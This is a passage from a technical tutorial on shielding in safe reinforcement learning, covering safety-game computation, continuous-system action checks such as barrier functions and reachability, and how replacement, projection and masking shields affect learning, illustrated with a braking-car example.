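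Wonham and Ramadge, in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, showed how to compute this sublanguage. They start with the whole legal language and repeatedly apply the same reduction until nothing changes. This takes finitely many steps if finite automata can describe the languages. The calculation is the same as the one for $W$, with sequences of events in place of states.

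Computer scientists developed their version, reactive synthesis, largely separately. Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2017) worked out a formal connection between the two in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*. Rüdiger Ehlers also co-authored the shielding paper.

### How the cost grows

The program above checks every remaining state again in each round, which is wasteful if a round removes only one or two. A faster version works backwards from the unsafe states and tracks how many actions still look safe in each state. In state (2, 3), for example, holding speed and accelerating both hit the wall, so the count starts at 3 and falls to 1. When the program finds that (0, 2) is dangerous, it looks up which actions can lead there, finds braking at (2, 3), and lowers that count to 0. This makes (2, 3) dangerous too, so the program then looks up which actions can lead to (2, 3) and repeats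 the process.

This version examines each transition at most once, so its running time is linear in the size of the game graph. *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) shows that it can skip the transitions that do not end in an unsafe or dangerous state. The car has 84 transitions without slips and 147 with them. The opponent in this game tries to reach a given set of states, and Fijalkow (2026), in the *Introduction* to a textbook on games played on graphs, calls the linear-time algorithm for that problem the most fundamental result in the book.

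The problem is the size of the graph. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), note that the time to compute a supervisor is polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states can be exponential in the number of the system's parts. In one of their examples, two users share a resource, and each is idle, requesting it or using it, which gives nine states together. Twenty such users would have about 3.5 billion.

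Long rules have a similar effect. If the car must be standing still exactly ten steps after every warning, for example, the automaton has to record which of the last ten steps had a warning. There are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible records, so the car's 28 states become 28,672. Each further step of delay doubles the number.

The most effective remedy is to leave out variables that do not affect safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) applies this to the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Each dot is either present or eaten, so each one doubles the number of states. The dots affect the score but not whether a ghost catches the player. In one maze, leaving them out reduced the model from about $10^{50}$ states to about $10^{12}$.

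That was still far too many to analyse at once. Jansen and colleagues therefore looked only ten steps ahead, treated each situation and each ghost separately, and ignored ghosts too far away to matter. Their largest maze, with four ghosts, took 269,426 separate calculations and about five and a half hours on a single processor core. These shields limit the probability of being caught but don't rule it out. In the largest maze, the agent scored better with the shield but still won no games during training, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding it. Stopping the removal of states early also checks safety only a limited number of steps ahead, so it has the same weakness.

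Könighofer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the best shielding methods can handle environments with billions of states, and that real applications may need far more. They cite a later version of the Pac-Man work, so the figure probably refers to models analysed in pieces over a short horizon. Computing a complete winning region at that size is harder. With three actions and two outcomes for each, a billion states have up to six billion transitions. Many experiments use much smaller models. Those in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) have between 81 and about 100,000 states.

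### Spotting mistakes in the result

Some mistakes in the requirement or the model are obvious once the program has finished. The clearest sign is an empty winning region. For example, if an engineer enters 1 instead of 0 as the car's lowest speed, the car can never stop, and the program removes every state within seven rounds. An empty region can also mean that the model is right but the requirement is impossible to meet. Könighofer and colleagues write that the practical solution is then to lower the requirement, if possible.

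In other cases the region is not empty but does not contain the starting state. For example, the state (4, 3) is inside the region when the model has no slips, but outside it when slips are possible. The program can output the opponent's winning moves as a concrete example of a crash, here the two slips in a row. The engineer can then decide whether two slips in a row can really happen or whether the model is too pessimistic.

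The region may also contain the starting state but leave the agent nothing useful to do. If the engineer allows for slips of up to six cells, 14 states remain, and in all of them the only verified actions stop the car or keep it stationary. To detect this, the engineer has to search forward from the starting state, using only verified actions, and see where the car can go, because a count of the remaining states would not reveal it.

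Even the model with one-cell slips fails this test. A car at (1, 0) cannot move forward, because it might slip into the wall. With the verified actions, the car reaches (0, 0) only if it slips on its last move, so with a 1% chance of slipping, at most 1% of drives from (6, 0) end there. The failure occurs because the task requires more precision than the car has, not because $\varphi$ is wrong. The engineer could solve the problem by counting a car one cell from the wall as parked.

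All these signs indicate a model or requirement that is too strict. A model or requirement that is too lenient produces no such signs, because it makes the winning region larger. For example, the model that leaves out slips keeps 24 states instead of 21 and lets the car park exactly at the wall, so its result looks better than the correct one.

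## Checking actions in continuous systems

The program in the previous section needs a list of states, but a car's distance and speed can take any value. An engineer can divide each variable into intervals and treat each combination of intervals, called a cell, as one state. With 100 intervals per variable, a car with two variables has 10,000 cells, but a drone with ten variables has $10^{20}$. For systems like the drone, engineers evaluate $\varphi$ while the system runs, and only for the current state and the action the agent has just proposed.

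In this section, the braking car moves continuously. Its state is its distance $d$ from the wall in metres and its speed $v$ in metres per second. Every half second, the agent picks an acceleration between −4 and +2 m/s², and the car holds it until the next choice. The speed never falls below 0. Under full braking, the car needs $v^2/8$ metres to stop, or 12.5 m from 10 m/s.

### Testing against a precomputed set

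If the engineer has computed a control invariant set in advance, the program again checks that every possible next state lies in it. A continuous disturbance allows infinitely many next states, so the program encloses them in a simple shape. Krasowski and colleagues use a zonotope, which has a centre $c$ and a matrix $G$ whose columns are called generators:

$$Z=\{c+G\beta \mid -1\le\beta_i\le 1\}.$$

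They store the invariant set as a list of flat sides, $\{s \mid Cs\le q\}$, with one row of $C$ and one entry of $q$ for each side. The zonotope lies inside the set exactly when

$$Cc+|CG|\mathbf{1}\le q,$$

where the absolute value applies to each entry and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The term $Cc$ measures how far the centre reaches towards each side, and $|CG|\mathbf{1}$ adds the furthest that the generators can extend in the same direction.

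Suppose a system has a single variable $s$ that must stay in the set $|s|\le 1$. The next state is $s+a+w$, where the disturbance $w$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2. From $s=0.5$, the action $a=0.2$ gives $c=0.7$ and $G=0.2$. The two sides of the set are $s\le 1$ and $-s\le 1$, so

$$Cc+|CG|\mathbf{1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.7+0.2\\-0.7+0.2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.9\\-0.5\end{pmatrix}\le\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},$$

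and the action passes. The action $a=0.4$ gives $c=0.9$ with the same $G$. The first entry is then 1.1, so the action fails, because the disturbance could carry the state out of the set.

The test works only if the set is control invariant, which depends on how strongly the agent can act. If actions range from −0.5 to 0.5, the agent can get from $s=1$ to a centre of 0.5, which passes. If they range only from −0.1 to 0.1, the lowest centre it can reach is 0.9, which fails.

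A subset of an invariant set, chosen for its convenient shape, can also fail to be invariant. For example, the set of states with $d\ge 1.5v$ and $v\le 12$ has straight sides, and the car can stop in time from every state in it. But from 15 m and 10 m/s, half a second of full braking takes the car to 10.5 m and 8 m/s, where the set requires at least 12 m. The car is still safe, since it needs only 8 m to stop, but it has left the set even though it braked as hard as it could.

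Each test takes only a few multiplications. Most of the computation happens earlier, when the set is computed and converted into a list of sides. The algorithm that Krasowski and colleagues use produces the set in generator form, and the number of sides can grow very quickly with the number of variables. A zonotope with 30 generators has at most 60 sides in two dimensions but can have 285,012 in six. They converted the sets for a pendulum with two variables and a simplified drone with six, and report that the conversion takes too much computation for larger systems.

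### Simulating the action and then a backup

A program can also check an action without a large precomputed set. It predicts what happens if the agent takes the action and a backup controller then takes over. Let $R_k$ be a set that contains every state the system can be in after $k$ steps of this plan. The function returns 1 if

$$R_1,\dots,R_N\subseteq S_s\quad\text{and}\quad R_N\subseteq M,$$

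where $M$ is a control invariant set, called the safe terminal set. It can be small and simple. For the car, $M$ contains the states in which it is standing still short of the wall, and the backup controller is full braking. Where the system could also fail between two steps, the sets have to cover the time in between.

Suppose the car is 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s. If it holds its speed for half a second, it has 15 m left and needs 12.5 m to stop, so the action passes. If it instead accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second, it has 14.75 m left at a speed of 11 m/s and needs about 15.1 m to stop, so the action fails.

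The car holds its speed and is now 15 m from the wall. Holding its speed again would leave 10 m, which is too little to stop in, so this time the check fails. The agent still has a safe action because the earlier check covered a complete plan of holding the speed once and then braking until the car stops. The car has carried out the first step, and the prediction covered every state it could be in now, so it can now brake and stop 2.5 m from the wall.

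The same argument applies at every step. If a new check succeeds, the agent has a new plan. If the check fails or doesn't finish in time, the agent takes the next action of the old plan, and the rest of that plan is still safe. Once the old plan runs out, the system is in $M$, and a known controller keeps it there.

A single simulation is enough only if the model is exact and has no randomness. If the brakes deliver anything between 3 and 4 m/s², the program must assume the weakest braking. The car may then need 16.7 m to stop from 10 m/s, and holding speed with 20 m left fails the check. For nonlinear systems with bounded disturbances, set-based reachability analysis computes sets that enclose all the states the system can reach. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the computation required grows only polynomially with the number of state variables for most ways of representing the sets.

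The choice of horizon and terminal set also affects which actions pass. Braking from 10 m/s takes 2.5 seconds, so a check with a 2-second horizon rejects every action at that speed, even on an empty road. Moving obstacles are harder because standing still may not remain safe. Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to use a time-varying terminal set in the search-based version of this check while keeping Proposition 1 valid.

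How much the check allows depends mostly on the backup. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent whose backup brakes in front of an obstacle when it could have steered around it. The method checks the agent's proposals with the usual backup simulation. When a proposal fails, a planner searches for a better replacement, using only paths on which the backup could still take over from every state. In tasks with moving obstacles, the agent needed about 25 interventions per episode, compared with 124 when the backup itself took over.

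The planner needed 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimized code, which would use up most of the braking car's half second. Banerjee and colleagues also assume a perfect model without randomness. Other methods search during the check itself and accept an action if *any* sequence of further actions leads safely to the terminal set. They verify more actions than a fixed backup does, but they must solve an optimization problem at every step. For fast systems with disturbances, this is often feasible only when the model is linear.

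### Control barrier functions

With a control barrier function, a single inequality replaces the simulation. The method applies to systems whose motion has the form

$$\dot s=f(s)+B(s)\,a,$$

where $\dot s$ is the rate at which the state changes, so the action enters linearly. The barrier function $h$ assigns each state a number, and the states with $h(s)\ge 0$ must all be in $S_s$. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, give the standard condition. In every state with $h(s)\ge 0$, the agent must have an action that satisfies

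$$\nabla h(s)\cdot\bigl(f(s)+B(s)\,a\bigr)+\alpha(h(s))\ge 0.$$

The first term is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The inequality lets $h$ fall quickly while it is large, more slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all once it reaches zero. The states with $h(s)\ge 0$ therefore form a control invariant set, and $\varphi$ returns 1 for the actions that satisfy the inequality.

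For the car, $h=d-v^2/8$ works. It is the distance that would be left after full braking. If $\alpha(h)$ is a constant $k$ times $h$, the inequality becomes

$$-v-\frac{va}{4}+k\left(d-\frac{v^2}{8}\right)\ge 0.$$

At 20 m and 10 m/s, $h$ is 7.5. With $k=1$, the acceleration must be at most −1 m/s², so the car must already brake gently. Setting $k=2$ allows any acceleration up to the maximum of +2 m/s². A small $k$ therefore blocks safe actions, while a large $k$ lets the car approach fast and brake late.

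But the inequality has to hold at every instant, and the agent chooses an action only twice a second. With $k=2$, the car may accelerate at 2 m/s², but after half a second it is 14.75 m from the wall at 11 m/s and can no longer stop in time. If the agent chose ten times a second, the acceleration limit would fall to about 0.7 m/s² after the first tenth of a second. Guarantees for computer-run controllers therefore depend on a short enough time step, and sometimes on an added margin.

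The main difficulty is finding a valid $h$. For the car, $h$ has to account for the limits of the brakes in every state of its set. The distance itself, $h=d$, does not. Its rate of change is $-v$, which does not depend on the action, so the inequality reduces to $v\le kd$. At 1 m and 10 m/s with $k=2$, $h$ is positive but no action satisfies the inequality.

A barrier function for the car can be derived with one line of school physics, but there is no general formula for complex systems. Sum-of-squares programming, a common method, generally requires the dynamics, control inputs and barrier function to be polynomials, and the engineer has to guess which terms to include. Vertovec and colleagues describe finding a barrier function with the largest possible invariant set as an ongoing challenge.

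### Barrier functions with a learned backup

Backup barrier functions avoid this search by building $h$ from a simulation. Let $s_t$ be the state after the backup controller has run for $t$ seconds from state $s$, $g$ the margin to failure, and $g_M$ a function that is at least 0 exactly in the terminal set. Then

$$h(s)=\min\left\{\min_{0\le t\le T} g(s_t),\; g_M(s_T)\right\}.$$

This number is at least 0 exactly when the backup stays safe for $T$ seconds and ends in the terminal set. The smallest distance the car reaches during full braking is $d-v^2/8$, so the simulation gives the same function as above without a derivation by hand.

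The formula works for any fixed backup controller, but a poor one gives a small set. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) therefore train a neural network as the backup in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*. Training rewards the network only for reaching the terminal set safely, and the reward shrinks with each step, so the network learns first to arrive safely and then to arrive quickly. Near a resting point of the system, a simple linear controller takes over, and only this small region needs a proof of invariance.

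In the test, a simulated drone with ten state variables had to follow a vertical loop. The loop rose half a metre above a ceiling the drone was not allowed to cross. The drone could recover from 60% of the states relevant to the task with a hand-designed backup and from 84% with the learned one. Near the ceiling, the learned backup raised the share from 35.5% to 69.3%. The typical position error fell from 1.34 m to 0.59 m because the drone could follow the loop more closely before it had to turn away.

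The drone never crossed the ceiling in 10,000 test episodes, and each decision took 0.62 milliseconds. The check has to stay in place after training, because no episode was safe when Yun and colleagues removed it from the trained system. Their proof assumes a known model without disturbances and a sufficiently fast controller.

Rabiee and Safari (2025), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, train the backup while the agent is learning its task. They start with two hand-designed backups for a simulated pendulum and add a neural network as a third. A state counts as recoverable if any of the three can bring the pendulum safely to a terminal set. The highest-reward position was outside the region covered by the first two backups, but after 100 episodes of training the enlarged region included it. There were no safety violations during training.

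The guarantee holds even if the network is useless at first, because a bad network fails the simulation and adds no states, but the two original backups still work. Rabiee and Safari update the network only between episodes. Changing a backup during an episode could invalidate the plan that the agent is relying on.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

All the methods so far can miss safe actions because they depend on a particular shape, backup or function. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest control invariant set. As in the previous section, it treats the disturbance as an opponent. Each state gets the value

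$$V(s)=\max_{\text{agent}}\;\min_{\text{disturbance}}\;\min_{t\ge 0}\;g(s_t),$$

which is the smallest margin the system will reach if the agent acts as well as possible and the disturbance as harmfully as possible. The agent chooses as the system runs and can respond to what the disturbance does. The states with $V(s)\ge 0$ form the largest set from which the agent can stay safe.

For the car, $V$ is again $d-v^2/8$, because its safest action is to brake fully. For most systems, a program has to solve a partial differential equation for $V$ on a grid of states. The safe and unsafe regions can have any shape, an advantage over zonotopes. Krasowski and colleagues describe controllers that let the agent act freely inside the safe set and switch to the optimal safe controller at its border.

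The grid requires too much computation for most robots. Krasowski and colleagues say the method is limited to systems with about four state variables, except for those with special structure. Yun and colleagues used a grid of 201 × 121 × 201 points, or almost five million, to map the recoverable states of a simple vehicle with three variables. A grid for their ten-variable drone would have about $10^{23}$ points at 200 points per variable.

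The result is exact in theory, but the numerical solution has rounding and grid errors, so a sound check has to leave a margin for them. When the grid is small enough to compute, engineers can use the result to judge methods that need less computation. For the three-variable vehicle at one fixed speed, Yun and colleagues found that their learned backup, with a longer horizon, covered 98% of the largest set.

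### Proved conditions and monitors

Engineers can also derive the condition for a safe action by hand and have a computer check the proof. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) does this for one car following another. The model is a program that repeatedly picks an acceleration and then lets the cars move according to differential equations. Fulton and Platzer used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the cars never collide, however often this loop repeats.

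The proof covers all positive values of three constants. $A$ is the acceleration with which the follower can open the gap, $B$ the acceleration with which it can close it, and $T$ the longest time between decisions. If the gap is $r$ and changes at rate $u$, the follower may close in only if

$$r+uT-\frac{BT^2}{2}-\frac{(u-BT)^2}{2A}\ge 0.$$

The first three terms give the gap after $T$ seconds, and the last is the distance the follower then needs to match the leader's speed. The wall can be treated as a leader that does not move. With $r=20$, $u=-10$, $A=4$, $B=2$ and $T=0.5$, the left-hand side is −0.375, so the car is not allowed to accelerate, which agrees with the simulation above.

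Evaluating such a formula takes almost no time, but it covers only the choices the engineer put into the model. In Fulton and Platzer's model, the follower may keep its relative speed constant only if that speed is zero. This rule would not allow the wall car to hold 10 m/s at a distance of 20 m, although doing so is safe.

Another program uses the proof to produce two checks that run with the system. The controller monitor checks whether an action satisfies the proved condition and serves as $\varphi$. The model monitor compares the states before and after each action and returns false if the equations cannot explain the change. The guarantee holds as long as the model monitor never returns false.

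A model monitor detects an error only after it has happened. Suppose the wall car holds its speed of 10 m/s from 20 m away, but slips to 14 m instead of 15 m. The monitor returns false, and the car can still brake in time because it needs 12.5 m. If it had started from 17.5 m, the check would only just have allowed it to hold its speed, and a slip of half a metre would have left it at 12 m, too close to stop. To be sure of detecting an error in time, the engineer needs a margin larger than the error a single step can cause, and a backup that still works when the model is wrong.

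Fulton and Platzer's agent may choose any action when the model monitor returns false, because the proof no longer establishes which actions are safe. If the system has a working brake, an engineer would probably prefer that the agent use it. Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the agent for returning to conditions that fit the model.

In tests from 12,848 starting states, agents trained without monitors crashed from about 10,500, even after 100,000 training steps, while agents trained with monitors never crashed. But most of the monitored agents' drives were poor. After the longest training, the monitored agent fell too far behind the leader from 96% of starting states and followed it properly from fewer than 4%, compared with fewer than 1% for the agent without monitors.

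The proof no longer applied when the simulator unexpectedly shifted the car's position in 5% of steps. Even so, only three to seven starting states led to a crash with the monitors, depending on training length, compared with more than 10,000 without them.

### Choosing a method

All five methods need a conformant model, but they differ in the systems they suit and in when the computer does the work.

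| Method | Type of system | When it is sound | How permissive it is | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precomputed invariant set | Linear or nonlinear, with few enough variables to list the set's sides | The set is control invariant and the zonotope contains every next state | Limited by the shape of the set | High in advance, very low per action |
| Prediction with a backup | Nonlinear, including many variables, with a known terminal set | The prediction covers every possible outcome | Limited by the backup and the horizon | One simulation or reachability calculation per action |
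| Control barrier function | Smooth motion in which the action enters linearly | The inequality can be met throughout the set and the controller is fast enough | Depends on $h$ and $\alpha$ | Finding $h$ is hard, and each check is quick |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Any shape of safe set, up to about four variables | Exact in theory, with a margin for numerical error in practice | Allows the most, since it finds the largest set | Grows exponentially with the number of variables, then a quick lookup |
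| Theorem proving | Systems with equations simple enough for a proof | A computer has checked the proof and the model monitor never returns false | Limited to the choices in the proved model | Expert work in advance, almost nothing per action |

Any of the five methods would work for a car on an empty road. Prediction with a backup is usually the most practical choice for a robot with ten or more variables, because the engineer only has to prove invariance for a small terminal set. If the robot must react within a few milliseconds, a backup barrier function can limit the extra computation to one simulation and a small optimization problem per decision.

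### Neural networks that predict safety

A neural network trained to predict whether an action is safe is not a sound $\varphi$, although it can handle many variables and answers quickly. Training makes its errors small on average over the examples, but a sound $\varphi$ must never output 1 for an unsafe action, even in states that no example covers. For example, at 20 m and 10 m/s, accelerating leaves the car 0.375 m short of the distance it needs, so a network that estimates the remaining distance with an error of half a metre may approve the action.

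In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a network to overestimate the probability of failure. The agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy and looks for one whose estimate is below a threshold. If it finds none, it takes the action with the lowest estimate. In the best case, this halved the rate of catastrophic failures compared with earlier methods. However, the network learns from a signal that appears only when the agent fails, so zero failures are impossible, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge. Their theorem instead limits the probability of failure. The network overestimates only on average, so its estimate for a particular action can still be too low.

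*A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the probability that the system leaves the set defined by a neural network barrier function. These bounds apply to physical safety only if that set lies inside the true safe set. Training encourages this by penalizing errors on recorded safe and unsafe states, but does not guarantee it.

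Verifying the network after training is one way to restore soundness. If a proof shows that the network's estimate of the car's remaining distance is never wrong by more than half a metre, the engineer can approve only actions with an estimate of at least half a metre, and every approved action is safe. For a learned barrier function, the verifier must prove that the inequality holds in every state of the set and that the set contains no unsafe state.

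Vertovec and colleagues check the barrier inequality by dividing the state space into small regions. For each region, a program computes linear upper and lower bounds on the network, its slope and the system's motion. If the lower bound on the left-hand side of the inequality is at least 0 throughout the region, the inequality holds there. If the bounds prove a violation, the program has found a counterexample, which the engineer can use for further training. Otherwise, the program splits the region in two and checks each half.

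On two benchmarks, the new method took 2 and 6 seconds, while a general-purpose solver took 11 and 30 minutes on the same networks. On two others, the solver ran out of time, but the new method finished in 25 seconds and in under two and a half minutes. The hardest benchmark took 36 minutes and required more than three million regions. The number of regions can grow quickly with the number of variables, so verification works best for small systems. Wu and colleagues note that proofs of invariance have been extremely difficult for all but the simplest dynamics.

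The other way is to use the network to choose the backup actions and simulate them with a trusted model to check whether they work. Yun and colleagues do this, as do Rabiee and Safari, and neither group has to verify its trained backup. When a learned backup makes a mistake, the simulation ends in a crash or outside the terminal set and $\varphi$ returns 0, whereas a safety predictor's mistake may let an unsafe action through.

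A learned backup policy does not make the check sound by itself, and a hard guarantee still requires a conformant model for the simulation. *RECREG* (2026) also trains a backup policy, but uses it to define sets of states that are safe with a certain probability, and considers that the shield may allow unsafe actions early in learning.

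## Keeping the learner to verified actions

A safety function sorts actions into verified and unverified ones. A shield also needs a rule for what to do when the agent would otherwise take an unverified action, and the learning algorithm needs a rule for what to record afterwards. Krasowski and colleagues sort shields into three kinds. Replacement swaps an unverified action for some verified one, projection swaps it for the nearest verified one, and masking removes unverified actions before the agent chooses. All three keep the agent equally safe, because the proof of Proposition 1 holds for any verified action, but they differ in how well the agent learns.

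### Replacement, projection and masking

Let $a$ be the action the agent proposes and $a^\varphi$ the action that the shield lets through. Under replacement,

$$a^\varphi=\begin{cases}a & \text{if } \varphi(s,a)=1,\\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\psi(s)$ is a verified action that does not depend on $a$. It can be a random draw from $A_\varphi(s)$ or the output of a backup controller. If there is too little time to search for verified actions, only the backup controller is practical.

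Projection solves a small optimization problem instead:

$$a^\varphi=\arg\min_{\hat a}\ \mathrm{dist}(a,\hat a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \varphi(s,\hat a)=1.$$

Finding the verified action nearest to the learner's choice requires a distance between actions. Accelerations have one, but the moves in a board game may not. If the safety condition comes from a control barrier function and the distance is Euclidean, finding the nearest action is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly.

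Masking changes the policy itself. It sets the probability of every unverified action to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi_m(a\mid s)=\frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'\in A_\varphi(s)}\pi(a'\mid s)}.$$

In the model without slips, suppose the braking car is in state (3, 2) and its policy brakes with probability 0.2, holds speed with probability 0.3 and accelerates with probability 0.5. Accelerating is unverified, so masking sets its probability to zero and divides the other two by their sum of 0.5, which gives 0.4 for braking and 0.6 for holding speed.

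| | Brake | Hold speed | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy without a shield | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Replacement by a random verified action | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Replacement by a backup that brakes | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Projection to the nearest verified action | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Masking | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

Only masking keeps the policy's original 2 to 3 ratio between the probabilities of braking and holding speed. Projection adds the entire probability of accelerating to that of holding speed, and the backup adds it to that of braking.

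Könighofer and colleagues call masking "pre-shielding" and the other two "post-shielding". A post-shield works with almost any learning algorithm because it only overwrites the algorithm's output. Masking requires an algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and some common algorithms have versions that do. Masking also requires checking every action, while replacement requires checking only the proposed action if a backup is ready.

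Masking is harder when actions are continuous. Krasowski and colleagues rescale the whole range of actions to fit inside the verified range, but their formula requires both ranges to be boxes with the same centre. The continuous braking car of the previous section has accelerations from −4 to +2 m/s², a range centred on −1. When the car can only just stop in time, −4 is the only verified action. No range centred on −1 fits inside that, so this version of masking would leave the car without an action.

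Projection works for this car but makes it drive badly. At 20 m from the wall and 10 m/s, the largest acceleration that passes the check is about 1.75 m/s². If the agent proposes 2 m/s², projection gives 1.75, and half a second later the car can avoid the wall only by braking as hard as it can. Krasowski and colleagues found in their experiments that projecting to the edge of the verified set often left few verified actions at the next step, and that small numerical errors sometimes left the optimization problem without a solution. They suggest projecting to a point some way inside the set.

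A shield can also consider task performance when choosing a replacement action. In the shielding paper by Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* instead uses a model of the environment to simulate the next few steps, including the shield's corrections, and updates a temporary copy of the agent's action values. The agent then picks the action with the highest value in that copy. The action still has to pass the usual check, so a poor simulation can lower reward but not safety. In small grid worlds, even a short lookahead was sometimes enough to find the best path.

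### Which action and reward to learn from

Suppose the agent proposes accelerating at (3, 2) and the shield makes it hold speed. The car moves to (1, 2) and receives a reward of −1. Krasowski and colleagues describe four ways to record this step for learning, which they call learning tuples, and all four include the true next state.

| Learning tuple | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
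| Naive | Accelerate | −1 |
| Adaption penalty | Accelerate | −1 minus a penalty |
| Safe action | Hold speed | −1 |
| Both | One record for each action | −1 minus a penalty for accelerating, −1 for holding speed |

The naive record correctly describes the car and shield together, because *proposing* to accelerate does lead to (1, 2). Accelerating itself does not take the car there, so only the safe-action record correctly describes the car alone. Which record to use depends on how the algorithm learns.

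An off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, can learn from actions that another policy chose. Q-learning estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Holding speed at (3, 2) gives valid information about the value of holding speed there, whichever policy chose the action.

An on-policy algorithm, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), assumes that its current policy chose the recorded actions. In its simplest form, the method adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

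$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[Q(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right],$$

averaged over the states it visits. Here $Q$ is the return to expect if the agent keeps following its current policy. The average is over actions drawn from the policy. In the example above, the policy holds speed in 30% of its visits to (3, 2), but under projection the car does so in 80%. If the algorithm records executed actions, holding speed gets about 2.7 times its proper weight and accelerating never appears. Recording the proposals avoids this, because the policy really did choose them.

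Könighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the action the shield chose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, likewise recommends that the critic, the part of the learner that estimates returns, learn from the executed action. This advice is good for off-policy learning but can harm on-policy learning. In the pendulum experiments of Krasowski and colleagues, PPO with discrete actions learned from executed actions under projection. After training, the shield still corrected 28% of the policy's actions, and the mean reward was −0.52. When PPO learned from its proposed actions with a penalty, the trained policy needed practically no corrections and the mean reward was −0.14.

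Walter and colleagues found broadly similar results when they recorded proposed actions without telling the learner about the shield. On a pendulum task, projection raised PPO's mean return from −596 to −10 but lowered that of soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm, from −14 to −1,083. They had expected an off-policy method to perform better, and attribute the failure to its reliance on the probability of the chosen action, which no longer matches what the system does.

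Q-learning with masking needs one further change. Its usual update compares the current estimate with the reward plus the best estimate at the next state, and the maximum must now cover only verified actions:

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'\in A_\varphi(s')}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a).$$

Without this restriction, an action that the car never tries could distort the estimates. The best possible return from (3, 2) is −3, for the three steps it takes to park. If every estimate starts at 0, the estimate for accelerating there stays at 0, because masking keeps the car from trying it. An unrestricted maximum would then be 0, so the learner would always overestimate the value of (3, 2).

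### Penalties for interventions

A penalty for proposing unverified actions, or intervention penalty, discourages the agent from proposing them. The main problem with crash penalties is that they must be large enough to outweigh the gain from taking a risk. An intervention penalty can have any size above zero, because the shield already prevents the crash. It also leaves the best achievable return unchanged, since the agent can always avoid the penalty by proposing the verified action directly.

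That argument applies to perfect learning, and a penalty can still do harm during training. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) studies agents without masks in games where most actions are useless most of the time. For example, descending a staircase works only on a staircase. An agent that starts in a corridor learns there that "descend" is a bad action. Because one neural network handles all states, the agent also becomes less likely to choose "descend" on a staircase it has not reached yet.

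Zabounidis and colleagues proved a bound for a simplified policy with $n$ actions. If the action is worse than a valid one in every visited state, and the network represents those states and the unvisited state $s^*$ similarly enough, then after $T$ updates

$$\pi_T(a\mid s^*)\le\frac{e^{-K_T}}{n},$$

where $K_T$ is the total downward push so far. The probability of descending can therefore shrink exponentially before the agent ever sees a staircase. Masking prevents this, because a masked action has probability zero in the corridor and the updates there do not push it down.

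An intervention penalty could have the same side effect. If the braking car spends its early training near the wall, where accelerating is usually unverified, it may learn not to accelerate even on an open road. Masking seems better when an action is rarely allowed but essential to the task.

### What happened in experiments

In 2023, Krasowski and colleagues published the first benchmark to compare all three kinds of shield. The agent had to balance an inverted pendulum in one task and stabilize a quadrotor drone in the other. The drone could move only in a vertical plane and was pushed by random disturbances. They trained five algorithms, counting the discrete and continuous versions of PPO separately, with ten random seeds for each configuration. Every shield used the same control invariant set, so differences in the results came from how each shield changed the actions.

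None of the three methods violated the safety requirements, as proved. The agents without shields all violated them during training, even after their returns had levelled off. On the quadrotor task, replacement with a random verified action earned the highest average reward and needed far fewer interventions than projection. Penalizing interventions improved both replacement and projection, and both then beat the average of the unshielded agents.

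Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement as the simplest method for continuous actions, ideally with a penalty, and masking for discrete ones. The evidence for this ranking is fairly limited. Both tasks reward the agent for staying near a resting point in the middle of the safe set, so a random verified action is rarely a bad one, though it could be on a motorway. They also tested continuous masking only in its restricted form, with boxes, which did well on the pendulum but had mixed results on the quadrotor.

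Könighofer and colleagues demonstrate a shield in a setting where danger comes from another agent. A drone has to deliver packages in a grid world with buildings and a second drone. The shield's model treats the second drone as an opponent trying to collide with the first, so the guarantee holds however the second drone flies. The learner used PPO with a mask and received a reward for each delivery, a penalty for each collision and a small penalty for each step.

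On average over five runs, the shielded drone learned to deliver packages in a fraction of the time the unshielded one needed, and it never collided. The unshielded drone eventually reached a similar reward, but it collided many times before it learned to avoid the other drone. The shield sped up learning because it already handled the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone, so a shield should help less in tasks that are hard for other reasons.

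### Differentiating through a shield

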